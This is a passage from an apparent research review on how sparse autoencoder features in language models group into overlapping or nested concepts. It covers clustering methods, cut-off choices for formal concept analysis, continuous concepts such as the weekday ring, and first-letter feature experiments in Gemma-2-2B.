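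### Other ways to belong to several groups

Statisticians describe an item's groups with a membership vector, which has one entry per group. The entries can be yes or no, or graded. *Overlapping community detection in networks via sparse spectral decomposition* (2020) uses graded entries but favours vectors that are mostly zero, so that most items belong to one or a few groups. The main methods differ in their input, and each has a setting that affects how much overlap appears.

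| Method | Input | Setting that governs overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Additive clustering | Similarities between pairs | Number of groups |
| Mixed-membership model | Counts of features in documents | Number of topics, and how concentrated each topic should be |
| Fuzzy clustering | Positions of items in a space | An exponent called the fuzzifier |
| Link communities | A graph of linked items | Similarity at which links count as one group |
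| Clique percolation | A graph of linked items | Size of the cliques |
| Mapper | Distances, plus one number per item | How far neighbouring bins overlap |

The best-known mixed-membership model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. If SAE features take the place of words, one feature can have a high probability in several topics. One parameter sets how strongly the model concentrates each topic on a few features, and stronger concentration usually means less overlap. The probabilities are rarely exactly zero, so deciding which features belong to a topic also requires choosing a cutoff.

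Fuzzy clustering gives each item a share in every group, based on its distance from the group's centre. In the standard version, the share of group k is proportional to

r_k^(−2/(m − 1)),

where r_k is the distance to the centre and m is the fuzzifier. An item at distance 1 from one centre and 2 from another gets shares of 0.8 and 0.2 when m is 2, and of 0.67 and 0.33 when m is 3. The shares must add up to 1, which is awkward here. An eagle that fits the feathered and flying groups equally well gets half of each, and so does a salmon that is equally far from both. Additive clustering can give the eagle full membership in both groups and the salmon membership in neither.

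Link communities and clique percolation start from a graph. Suppose the features for Paris, London and Rome are all linked to each other, and so are those for Paris, Chanel and Dior, with no other links. Clique percolation finds cliques, which are sets of k items that are all linked to each other, and merges two cliques if they share k − 1 items. With k = 3, the two triangles share only Paris, so they stay separate and Paris belongs to both groups. With k = 2, every link is a clique, and all five features merge into one group because the two triangles share Paris.

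The link-community method groups links instead of items, and each item belongs to every group that contains one of its links. The method compares two links that meet at an item by how many neighbours their other ends share. In this graph, the Paris–London and Paris–Chanel links have a similarity of 0.2, while pairs of links within the same triangle have a similarity of 0.6 or 1. With a cut-off of 0.4, only Paris belongs to two groups. A cut-off of 0.1 produces a single group, and a cut-off of 0.8 puts each of the five features in two groups.

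Mapper, a method from topological data analysis, assigns each item a number, such as its position along some direction, and divides the range of numbers into overlapping bins. It then clusters the items within each bin and links two clusters if they share a member, which can happen only if the bins overlap. With bins from 0 to 4 and from 3 to 7, for example, any item between 3 and 4 falls into both bins and therefore into two clusters, regardless of its meaning.

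### Clusters of words in BERT

Work on BERT began with methods that do not allow overlap. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) collected activation vectors for about 210,000 word occurrences in news text. They used hierarchical clustering to sort the vectors into 1,000 groups, with each occurrence in exactly one group. Three annotators examined 279 groups from the last layer and found 243 meaningful.

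The labels show overlap that the clusters could not. Annotators could give a cluster several labels, and many clusters needed them. For instance, one consisted of hyphenated adjectives, and another might contain country names that all begin with a capital letter. Spelling and meaning group words differently, and a cluster defined by both gives little information about which words share only one.

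The annotators also judged whether a cluster would still be meaningful if combined with its sibling in the tree, and said yes for 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%). In one such pair, both clusters contained decimal numbers, but one had percentages and the other had amounts of money. This supports the tree's local groupings, but the annotators weren't asked about clusters on different branches, where a group that crosses branches would appear.

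In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) allow a word to belong to several groups. They first cluster the occurrences of each noun separately to find its senses, then cluster the senses of all nouns together. "Trial" can thus join one group for legal proceedings and another, with "test", for assessing a skill. On 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns, the word groups reached an F1 score above 0.60 against WordNet's sets of synonyms. Each occurrence belongs to only one group, so the overlap comes from words with several meanings. A single occurrence of "eagle" cannot be in both a feathered group and a flying group.

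### SAE features that fire together

Few researchers have studied SAE features with methods that allow groups to overlap. A brief search of preprints in early October 2026 found no study that applies link communities, clique percolation or a similar method to these features. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) calls the higher-order co-occurrence structure shared across features "largely unexamined". Zhang and colleagues' feature families can share members by definition, but most researchers who group features by co-occurrence put each feature in a single group.

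*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example. Li and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They counted two features as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They then turned these counts into similarities and applied spectral clustering, which assigns every feature to one of a chosen number of "lobes". With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

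Li and colleagues then asked whether features in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions. They clustered the features again by direction alone and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. In a second test, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

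Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the link between co-occurrence and direction. But features arranged in a tree, in overlapping groups or along a smooth gradient could all produce this link, and the method can't detect overlapping groups because it doesn't allow groups to overlap.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) forms much smaller groups. It links the 1% of feature pairs whose firing is most strongly related, then divides the resulting graph with the Leiden algorithm, which also puts each feature in only one group. Removing groups with fewer than four features leaves 814 groups.

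The number of groups in such a graph depends on a resolution setting. In *ISBC* (2026), which groups the entries of yes-or-no codes derived from text embeddings, raising the resolution from 0.5 to 2 increased the number of groups with several members from 10 to 15. Each feature, meaning an entry in the code, belongs to only one group, but the groups of documents overlap because a document can activate features from several groups.

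The length of text also affects which features appear linked. Winnicki and colleagues record which features are present in each sentence, then combine the sentences into paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Two features that never occur in the same sentence can easily occur in the same chapter, so longer units tend to add links. A study of overlap would therefore need to show that its groups don't depend on one choice of length.

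Topological graphs allow more overlap because each node is a set of features and, under the general definition, a feature can belong to several nodes. Examples exist for features from the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 small. One graph has a long arm that runs from abstract ideas to specific people and organisations. These examples use different software from Mapper and don't include a count of features shared between nodes, so they show little about how common overlap is.

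### Topics made of features

Mixed-membership models allow an SAE feature to belong to several groups. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez et al., 2025) applies LDA to counts of how often each SAE feature's activation in a document exceeds the 80th percentile of that feature's non-zero values. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley, the three main topics were one on religion, one on history and civic life, and one on race and cultural identity. A feature for slavery could have a high weight in both of the last two.

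Zheng and colleagues, however, aim to describe documents. They filter out features they consider irrelevant to topics, such as low-level grammatical ones, and evaluate the topics on how coherent they are and how well they describe the texts. Neither test measures whether features need to belong to several topics.

Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, test a similar method against known document categories, using SAEs trained on document embeddings. On a collection of newsgroup posts, LDA with SAE features reached a micro-averaged F1 score of 0.677, compared with 0.577 for the best of six other topic models. On Reuters news stories, which can have several categories each, it scored 0.319, while LDA with ordinary words scored 0.345. The scores measure how well the topics sort documents, so a method without overlapping features could do equally well.

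*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) treats each feature as a small topic and merges features into broader topics with k-means clustering. Each feature therefore belongs to only one broader topic, although a document can still have many.

### Groups within the decoder directions

The closest approach to additive clustering is the meta-SAE of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. It is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. The original SAE had 49,152 features for GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE rebuilds each of their directions from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four on average:

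d_i ≈ Σ_k a_ik u_k,

where u_k is the direction of meta-latent k and a_ik is its strength in feature i. If the directions u_k have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, then, apart from a constant offset,

d_i · d_j ≈ Σ_k a_ik a_jk.

This is additive clustering with graded memberships. The similarity of two features is a sum over the meta-latents they share. Leask and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it is only approximate because the 2,304 meta-latent directions cannot all be at right angles in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space.

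The groups are large: with four meta-latents per feature, the average meta-latent contributes to about 85 features. The feature for Albert Einstein combines meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system combines meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Android is a kind of operating system but is only associated with Californian cities, so some of these groups link related concepts without one being more general than the other.

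Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This suggests the meta-latents carry meaning, although they explain only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. The average of four meta-latents per feature is less informative, because the training method roughly fixes that number.

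A better question is whether the groups cross. The feature for rugby contains one meta-latent for sports and another for words that start with R. If the sports meta-latent also contributes to a feature for tennis, and the R meta-latent to a feature for rivers, then the two groups cross: both include rugby, but neither contains the other. Counting these crossings among all 2,304 meta-latents would test the view directly, provided that the same procedure found few crossings in artificial directions built from a tree.

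## Whether graded activations can be turned into a yes-or-no table

Two groups cross only if they share an item, so counting crossings requires a rule for membership. A language model's activations are graded and don't come with such a rule. To turn them into a formal context, a yes-or-no table of which objects have which attributes, researchers have to choose the objects, the attributes and the cut-off above which an object counts as having an attribute. Each choice can create or remove overlaps.

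### Choosing the objects

Zhang and colleagues built such a table for Gemma-2-2B, with one row for each of the 168,964 vocabulary entries that consist only of English letters. A rare fragment therefore counts as much as a common word. They put two example lines before each token, such as one saying that "tartan" has the first letter T, and recorded which SAE features fired on the token itself. The table covers only this kind of prompt, which draws attention to spelling.

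Features overlap more when the table's objects are longer pieces of text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, describes an experiment that counts a feature as active on a 128-token snippet if it fires on any token in it. Suppose two features each fire on a random 1% of tokens but never on the same one. With tokens as objects, their activation sets are disjoint, as a tree allows. With snippets as objects, both features are active in about half of all snippets, and their sets overlap without either containing the other, which a tree does not allow. A real feature's activations cluster in particular texts, so the overlap would usually be smaller, but the same two features can still meet the tree condition when the objects are tokens and fail it when they are snippets.

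Giving every occurrence of a word its own row raises another difficulty, because the surrounding text shifts the activations. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the days of the week, which form a ring in one plane of Llama-3.1-8B's activation space. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered over a distance of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. When they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii, so most of the variation had come from the context moving all seven days together. With a fixed cut-off along a "Monday" direction, the same word could therefore count as Monday in one text but not in another, even though the days kept their relative positions.

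### Choosing the attributes

If the columns are SAE features, nobody has to list the attributes in advance, but a feature can be inactive on text that fits its label. Anthropic tested three features of Claude 3 Sonnet, with labels for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. Another Claude model rated how relevant each topic was to 160,000 snippets. The features were mostly inactive on the snippets with the highest ratings. One passage about the growth of nerve fibres scored 10 out of 10 for brain science, yet the brain science feature didn't fire on any of its tokens. A blank in that column means only that the feature was inactive, so reading it as "not about the brain" for this passage would put a false statement into the lattice.

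Human labels, and probe directions trained on them, give the table columns with clear meanings, but they can't reveal an attribute that nobody thought to include.

A redundant column adds concepts only if it is an imperfect copy. An exact copy of "flies" in the four-animal table adds none, because it adds no new set of animals. A copy that fires on the bat but not the eagle, as might happen after absorption, creates a concept for the bat alone and raises the total from seven to eight.

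### The cut-off on four animals

Suppose a model gives "flies" graded scores of 0.9 for the eagle, 0.6 for the bat, 0.2 for the penguin and 0.1 for the salmon. The other two columns are unchanged, with feathers marked for the eagle and penguin, and swimming for the penguin and salmon.

| Cut-off for "flies" | Animals that count as flying | Concepts | Direct parents of "eagle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | all four | 4 | (no concept of its own) |
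| 0.15 | eagle, bat, penguin | 5 | (no concept of its own) |
| 0.5 | eagle, bat | 7 | "feathers" and "flies" |
| 0.7 | eagle | 6 | "feathers" |
| 0.95 | none | 5 | (no concept of its own) |

At a threshold of 0.5, the table matches the original. At 0.7, the bat no longer counts as flying, which leaves only the eagle in the flying group. That group now fits inside the feathered group, so the eagle's concept has one parent instead of two. At 0.15, the penguin also counts as flying. The eagle then has no attribute that the penguin lacks, so it shares a concept with the penguin instead of having its own.

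The model is the same in every row. The eagle belongs to two crossing groups only when the cut-off is above 0.2 but not above 0.6. The penguin keeps two parents throughout, but only because its feathers and swimming don't depend on the flying score. In a real table, the feathers and swimming columns would have their own cut-offs.

The widest gap between scores, 0.4, lies between the penguin and the bat, which favours a cut-off of about 0.5. But the gap between the bat and the eagle is 0.3, and four scores are too few to choose between the two gaps. With thousands of objects, one could check whether the scores fall into two clumps with few scores between them. If they do, most reasonable cut-offs give nearly the same column.

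Published studies use different thresholds for counting a feature as active. Zhang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while studies of co-occurrence and topics have required an activation above 1 or above the feature's own 80th percentile. Most SAE activations are exactly zero, which is a reason to put the threshold there. However, which activations are zero depends on a learned offset in the feature's score. Training sets this offset to balance reconstruction against sparsity, whether or not the resulting group is meaningful.

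Xiong justifies his cut-off, halfway between the two groups' averages, by assuming that the groups are separable and that both kinds of error are equally bad. When an attribute is rare, this rule can fill its column mostly with false crosses. Suppose 1% of his 7,342 animal entries have some attribute, scores in both groups follow a bell curve, and the cut-off lies one standard deviation from each average. The column would then include about 62 of the 73 animals that have the attribute and about 1,150 that don't, so roughly 95% of its crosses would be false. His graded version of membership doesn't solve this problem, because it applies a confidence level before building any concepts.

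### Features that compete for a place

Top-K SAEs make a column harder to interpret, because a feature also has to outrank its competitors. Zhang and colleagues give a small example with three features and K = 2. For an input x, the scores are

z_1 = 1, z_2 = x + 2, z_3 = −x + 2.

At x = −2 the scores are 1, 0 and 4, and at x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0. Feature 1 has the second-highest score in both cases, so it is active. At x = 0 the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so feature 1 ranks last and is inactive. Because feature 1 scores 1 at all three inputs, no cut-off on its score could produce this column.

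A feature for birds might fire on "robin" in a plain sentence but not in a French news report, because features for French and for journalism outrank it. The table, and any lattice built from it, would then fail to class the robin in the report as a bird. In the Top-K SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined, when a letter feature misses a word that starts with its letter, it is usually because K other features score higher, even though its own score is positive.

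Top-K also gives nearly every row the same number of crosses, so K acts as a second cut-off. On the Gemma tokens, K ranged from 20 to 640 across SAEs, and each token activated K features whether it was a meaningless fragment or a word with many associations.

Competition can also remove false crosses. Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU and Top-K SAEs on ten classes of images and five review ratings. A single Top-K feature was the best match for 12 of these 15 categories. So a Top-K column can detect a category well even though its blanks are hard to interpret.

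### How one entry can change many concepts

Because a concept's extent and intent determine each other, the number of concepts can't exceed the number of possible sets on the smaller side of the table. With n objects and d attributes, the limit is

2^min(n, d).

One wrong entry in a yes-or-no table can halve the number of concepts in its lattice. Suppose a table has ten animals and ten attributes, so 100 entries, and each animal lacks exactly one attribute, a different one each time. Every set of attributes then picks out a different set of animals, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 concepts, the most a table of this size can have. If noise fills in one of the blanks, that attribute belongs to every animal and no longer distinguishes any of them. The other nine attributes give 2^9 = 512 concepts.

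SAE tables are much emptier than this. An SAE with 4,000 features could in theory produce up to 2^4000 concepts, a number with more than 1,200 digits. But in a Top-K SAE with K = 20, each token belongs to at most 2^20 concepts, one for every subset of its 20 features. The 168,964 Gemma tokens can therefore produce at most about 177 billion concepts with at least one member. The true number is probably far smaller, but even a small fraction of that limit would make the lattice too large for anyone to inspect.

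Missing crosses cause a different problem because their effects accumulate across the attributes in an intent. If ten features each fire on 90% of the words that start with s, and their misses are independent, all ten fire together on only 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of those words. Zhang and colleagues met this problem on real activations, even though they counted a feature as covering a human concept if it fired on only 70% of the concept's tokens. The intersection of all the covering features often failed to capture the concept, so by default they represent a concept by the one covering feature that fires on the fewest tokens.

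### Alternatives to a single cut-off

Fuzzy formal concept analysis keeps the scores and lets objects and attributes belong to a concept by degrees. The eagle and the bat share "flies" to degree 0.6, the lower of their two scores. To find the members of that concept, one asks how far each animal's own score satisfies a requirement of 0.6. The eagle and the bat satisfy it fully. The penguin scores 0.2, and the answer depends on which rule for implication the researcher adopts. With a the required degree and b the animal's score, Łukasiewicz's rule is

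min(1, 1 − a + b),

which makes the penguin a member to degree 0.6. Gödel's rule gives 1 if b is at least a and b otherwise, which makes it a member to degree 0.2. The researcher no longer chooses a cut-off but has to choose a logic. The space of possible concepts also grows. With eleven grades from 0 to 1, three attributes have 1,331 possible graded sets instead of eight. And to say how many parents the eagle has, one must still decide which degrees of membership count.

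Interval pattern structures describe a group by the range of its members' scores. The eagle and the bat have a range of 0.6 to 0.9 on "flies", 0 to 1 on "feathers" and exactly 0 on "swims". No other animal fits all three ranges, so the two form a concept without a cut-off. The method finds 13 concepts for the four animals, and some are hard to justify. For instance, the penguin and the bat form a group because their flying scores are both middling. The method also counts shared absences, so the eagle and the bat would stay together even if the bat's flying score dropped to 0.05, because neither swims.

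A variant with only lower bounds avoids this. It replaces "flies" with a column for each level, such as "flies at least 0.2" and "flies at least 0.6". The four animals then have eight concepts, the original seven plus one for the eagle, bat and penguin. A single badly placed cut-off can hide an overlap, but using every cut-off at once, as this variant does, finds overlaps almost everywhere. If two features rank the same tokens slightly differently, some level of one is likely to partly overlap some level of the other.

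Other remedies keep the yes-or-no table and prune the lattice. An "iceberg" lattice keeps only concepts that cover at least a minimum share of the objects. This removes many concepts that rest on a stray entry, but it also removes the small intersections where second parents appear. With a minimum of half the animals, the four-animal lattice keeps the top, "feathers", "flies" and "swims", but loses "eagle" and "penguin", which leaves a tree. The same could happen to the "appellant" feature in Shen and colleagues' graph. The feature was active on 484 of about 4.9 million token positions, so a minimum of 0.1% would remove its concept and those of two of its three parents.

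Stability scores measure how well a concept survives the loss of objects. The stability of a concept with extent A and intent B is the share of all subsets of A that still have exactly the attributes B in common:

stability = (number of subsets C of A with C′ = B) / 2^|A|.

"Flies" scores 0.5, because two of the four subsets of {eagle, bat} have only "flies" in common. "Feathers" scores 0.25, because removing either bird leaves the other with an extra attribute, which turns the concept into "eagle" or "penguin". The score does not measure the effect of changing the cut-off, and repeated rows inflate it. With ten identical penguins in the table, the stability of "feathers" would rise to almost 0.5 without any new kind of evidence. Computing the score exactly is also intractable for large lattices, so in practice researchers estimate it from random subsets.

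The simplest remedy is to build the lattice at many cut-offs and report the range over which each overlap persists. For the animals, this would show that the eagle has a second parent from 0.2 to 0.6 and the penguin has one at every level tested. This addresses the problem more directly than pruning does because it tests the choice of cut-off. However, five settings for each of 100 attributes would produce 5^100 tables, so a researcher would have to move all the cut-offs together or vary them one at a time. Either method could miss an overlap that depends on a particular pair of settings.

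### Concepts that vary continuously

These remedies assume that objects have attributes, at least to some degree. A more basic objection is that some concepts are positions along a curve, and any division of the curve into attributes is arbitrary.

The best-known case is the circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). They found it by grouping SAE features with similar decoder directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups reconstruct activations that lie on a circle, with days or months in calendar order. The paper calls a feature irreducible only if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The second condition excludes sets of mutually exclusive values, such as dog breeds when exactly one applies. Real features meet these conditions only approximately, but the day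 and month circles scored well on both.

They also showed that models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and it got 125 of 144 similar questions about months right. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions throughout the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. (GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.)

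A table with one column per day loses this circular arrangement. Its lattice has a top, a bottom and seven unrelated concepts in between, one for each day, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Adding columns for neighbouring pairs, such as "Monday or Tuesday", restores the ring. The lattice then has 16 concepts, with each day under two pairs. It still doesn't record the direction of the week. It shows that Sunday and Tuesday are Monday's neighbours but not which comes next, so it can't be used to work out which day is two days after Monday.

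The extra columns also give every day two parents, although "Monday or Tuesday" isn't a kind of day the way a bird is a kind of animal. If SAE features cover a continuous concept in overlapping patches, a count of crossing sets will include these patches along with real cases like the penguin.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, provide evidence that this happens. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found manifolds (loosely, smooth curves or surfaces) for temperature, age, colour and other concepts. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of the model. The SAEs spread each manifold over many features, although in principle a few features active along its whole length could represent it. Most of these features responded to a limited stretch, rising and falling smoothly, and neighbouring stretches overlapped. The researchers add that different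 ways of dividing a manifold into stretches can represent it equally well, which may be one reason why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different features. A lattice built from one division would have boundaries that a lattice built from another lacks.

### How a defender of lattices can answer

The weekday ring may not be continuous. Anthropic suggested a test in its 2024 notes. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a continuous representation. Engels and colleagues had already found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in October 2026, but found that stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation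 halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a shift of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the ring in layer 2, an early layer. The model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states. Bhalla and colleagues had earlier found that the output changed smoothly when they moved between days at layer 19. Gupta and colleagues also found smooth changes when they intervened at layer 28, which they attribute to that layer being close to the output. Their comparison of layers 2 and 28 does not show what happens in the middle of the model.

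If the days are separate states, a table with a column for each day omits no intermediate days, but it still omits their order and any uncertainty between them. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the two days became equally likely. For days two apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore record no day for a typical evenly balanced sentence, while a cut-off of 0.4 would record a single day, as if the sentence had expressed no doubt.

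The weekdays are also a favourable case for a yes-or-no table, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other truly continuous concepts for future work and caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify separate states.

For those concepts, the defender can point to how much survives in on-off data. Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was active, as +1 or −1, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

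p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i ).

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The term h_i accounts for how often feature i fires. After allowing for all the other features, the coupling J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two features describe the same concept. This method recovered separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias from an SAE's features. In a smaller test, similarity between decoder directions, which doesn't use activations, failed to separate colours, days and temperatures.

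A yes-or-no table can therefore preserve which features belong to a continuous concept. It can also preserve an input's rough position, since overlapping patches narrow down where the input lies. Some concepts that look continuous even suit a lattice. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned features for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and features for the decade. The year 1987 then belongs to one group with 1977 and to another with 1986. These groups overlap, but neither contains the other.

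However, Bhalla and colleagues returned to graded values to recover the shape itself, projecting the activations onto the directions of the features in a group. They also consider it unreliable to group features after training, because some features respond to several concepts. Dividing a temperature scale into finer patches gives a more precise position, but it also adds concepts with meaningless boundaries to the lattice.

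A defender of lattices would probably do best to claim only that a lattice could describe kinds and their attributes, while quantities such as temperature remain positions within a group of features. Researchers would then need a way to tell attributes from quantities before building the table. A reasonable first test is to look for a gap in the scores. A property whose scores fall into two clumps can become a column, and one whose scores are spread evenly should stay graded.

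## Whether the model's arrangement matches human categories

A column of the table can have a clear gap in its scores and still pick out a group with no name. Researchers usually check a feature by looking for a human category that fits it, and a hierarchy by comparing it with a human one. Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such comparisons can fail, and they apply it to a language model in the revised version of their paper.

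A human concept can be treated as a set of inputs, such as all tokens that start with s, and compared with the set of inputs that activates each feature. To see how an SAE has learned a concept, one collects the features that are active on all of the concept's inputs. One can also interpret a group of features by collecting the inputs on which they are all active. These two operations are the derivation operators of formal concept analysis.

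The two directions can give different answers, as they do for the bat in the four-animal table. Someone looking for the best feature for bats would choose "flies", while someone labelling that feature would write "flying animals". Both would be right, because a concept can have several features, each of which can cover several concepts.

### When a concept needs several features

Suppose a model places restaurant reviews on a line, from one star to five. A ReLU feature fires on everything to one side of a boundary, so it can isolate the one-star reviews by firing below 1.5. No single ReLU feature can isolate the three-star reviews, because any feature that fires on them also fires on all the lower-rated reviews or all the higher-rated ones.

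Two features can do it together. If x is the number of stars, let their scores be

z_1 = x − 2.5, z_2 = 3.5 − x.

Both scores are positive only for three-star reviews. A researcher who labelled each feature separately would write "three stars or more" and "three stars or fewer", and neither label names the concept that the two features identify together.

Zhang and colleagues prove general conditions under which ReLU features can separate a concept from all other inputs. The conditions depend on the concept's convex hull, which consists of its inputs and everything between them. One feature can separate the concept exactly when its hull and the hull of the other inputs don't touch. Several features firing together can separate it exactly when no other inputs lie in the concept's hull or come arbitrarily close to it. Three-star reviews fail the first condition but meet the second. "Extreme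 reviews", with one star or five, fail both because the moderate reviews lie between them. No number of ReLU features firing together can isolate that concept, but a single Top-K feature might, because the set of inputs that activate it can have separate pieces.

Combining features also increases how many concepts an SAE could represent. With one feature per concept, 4,000 features can represent at most 4,000 concepts. If pairs of features can also represent concepts, the limit rises to about 8 million.

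The theorems show which features could exist, but training may not produce them. In artificial data, the best single ReLU feature for a cluster surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.405, while seven features together reached 0.887. Another cluster needed only one feature in principle, but in one SAE the best single feature scored 0.475 and three together scored 0.996. These figures come from the best of ten training runs. A concept may therefore seem to need several features only because the SAE learned a poor dictionary.

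### A hierarchy that the labels don't contain

A second experiment used 12 partly overlapping clusters arranged in circles. For each cluster, the researchers found all the features active on every training example in that cluster. They defined the cluster's description as the set of inputs on which those features are all active.

When about two features were active per input, 59% of clusters in ReLU SAEs and 76% in Top-K SAEs had the same description as another cluster. When about 64 were active, 75% of descriptions in ReLU SAEs and 73% in Top-K SAEs were closed, meaning that they contained no other whole cluster. More active features therefore give more precise joint descriptions, even if each feature remains broad. But a closed description can still include large parts of other clusters, so being closed doesn't guarantee a match.

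A hierarchy appeared in these data even though no cluster is a kind of any other. The descriptions of inner clusters covered 92–95% of their neighbours further out, while the descriptions of outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their neighbours further in. This is probably because a flat boundary drawn on the near side of an inner cluster leaves the clusters beyond it on the same side as that cluster. This is a problem for every method that infers parents from inclusion, since activation sets can be nested because of where the inputs lie, without one concept being more general than the other.

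Nesting also affects labels. The researchers took the best combination of features for each cluster and labelled that combination with the cluster it fitted best. When the original cluster's description contained another whole cluster, the label was wrong in 83% of cases for ReLU SAEs and 80% for Top-K SAEs. When the original cluster lay inside another cluster's description and its own description contained no other cluster, the error rates were 2.5% and 4.8%.

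### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues used 36 public SAEs trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Half are ReLU and half are Top-K, and each type comes in three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features) with six levels of sparsity per size. The inputs were the 168,964 vocabulary tokens described earlier, and the human concepts included the 26 possible first letters. A linear classifier trained on the activations identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contain this information.

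For each concept, the researchers chose the smallest feature that fired on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. If there was no such feature, or if it fired on more than half of all tokens, the concept had no match. A feature counted as equivalent to a letter only if at least 70% of the tokens it fired on started with that letter.

Only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter met this standard (9% for Top-K and 2% for ReLU). Most often, in 55% of combinations, the feature fired on almost all of the letter's tokens and many others. These features typically fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The feature for b, for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox".

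Many of the extra tokens have the letter in second place. Each letter's feature fired on 25–90% of the tokens with the letter second but not first, compared with 3–27% of those with it in neither place. The researchers conclude that the SAE learns roughly "the letter near the start". "The letter is among the first two", three other simple descriptions and a rule written by a language model all scored only between 0.55 and 0.65 against the whole vocabulary. A small test sample can overstate how well a broad rule fits, because it contains too few of the tokens that the rule wrongly accepts. One rule for the b feature scored 0.93 on such a sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

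### Nested categories that don't stay nested

The researchers tested 1,614 nested pairs of concepts in each SAE, or 58,104 in total. The pairs included two- and three-letter prefixes, such as "st" within "s", and word lists, such as weekdays within "time". As a control, they replaced the smaller concept in each pair with a random subset of the same size from the larger one. The table shows the results in percent.

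| Pair | Strictly nested | Merged | Not nested | No feature for the larger concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.8 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Two-letter prefix in letter | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| Random subset of letter | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| Word list in group | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Random subset of group | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

(In the remaining pairs, the order was reversed.)

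The 0.8% figure is weak evidence about whether the features form a tree. In a merged pair, the smaller concept has no suitable feature of its own, so both concepts get the same one. A tree that stops at first letters would give this result. The 70% rule can also cause merging. If an SAE has two features for "st" words, each covering half of them, neither qualifies, and "st" merges with "s" even if both features lie inside the feature for "s".

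The pairs that are not nested matter more, because they are much rarer among random subsets. Zhang and colleagues trace them to the second letter. When a letter has a feature, that feature covers 96% of the prefixes that start with the letter, but 44% of prefixes are also covered by the feature for their second letter. The rule picks the smaller of the two features. In one Top-K SAE, the feature for w fires on 5,138 training tokens and the feature for t on 10,347, so "tw" is matched with w. The researchers conclude that a prefix has two parents in the SAE, unlike in the human hierarchy, and that their results support SAEs with a lattice or graph structure.

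### Could a different tree fit?

Features that don't match one human tree might still form a different, perfect tree that nobody would have drawn. But the published figures allow a stricter test.

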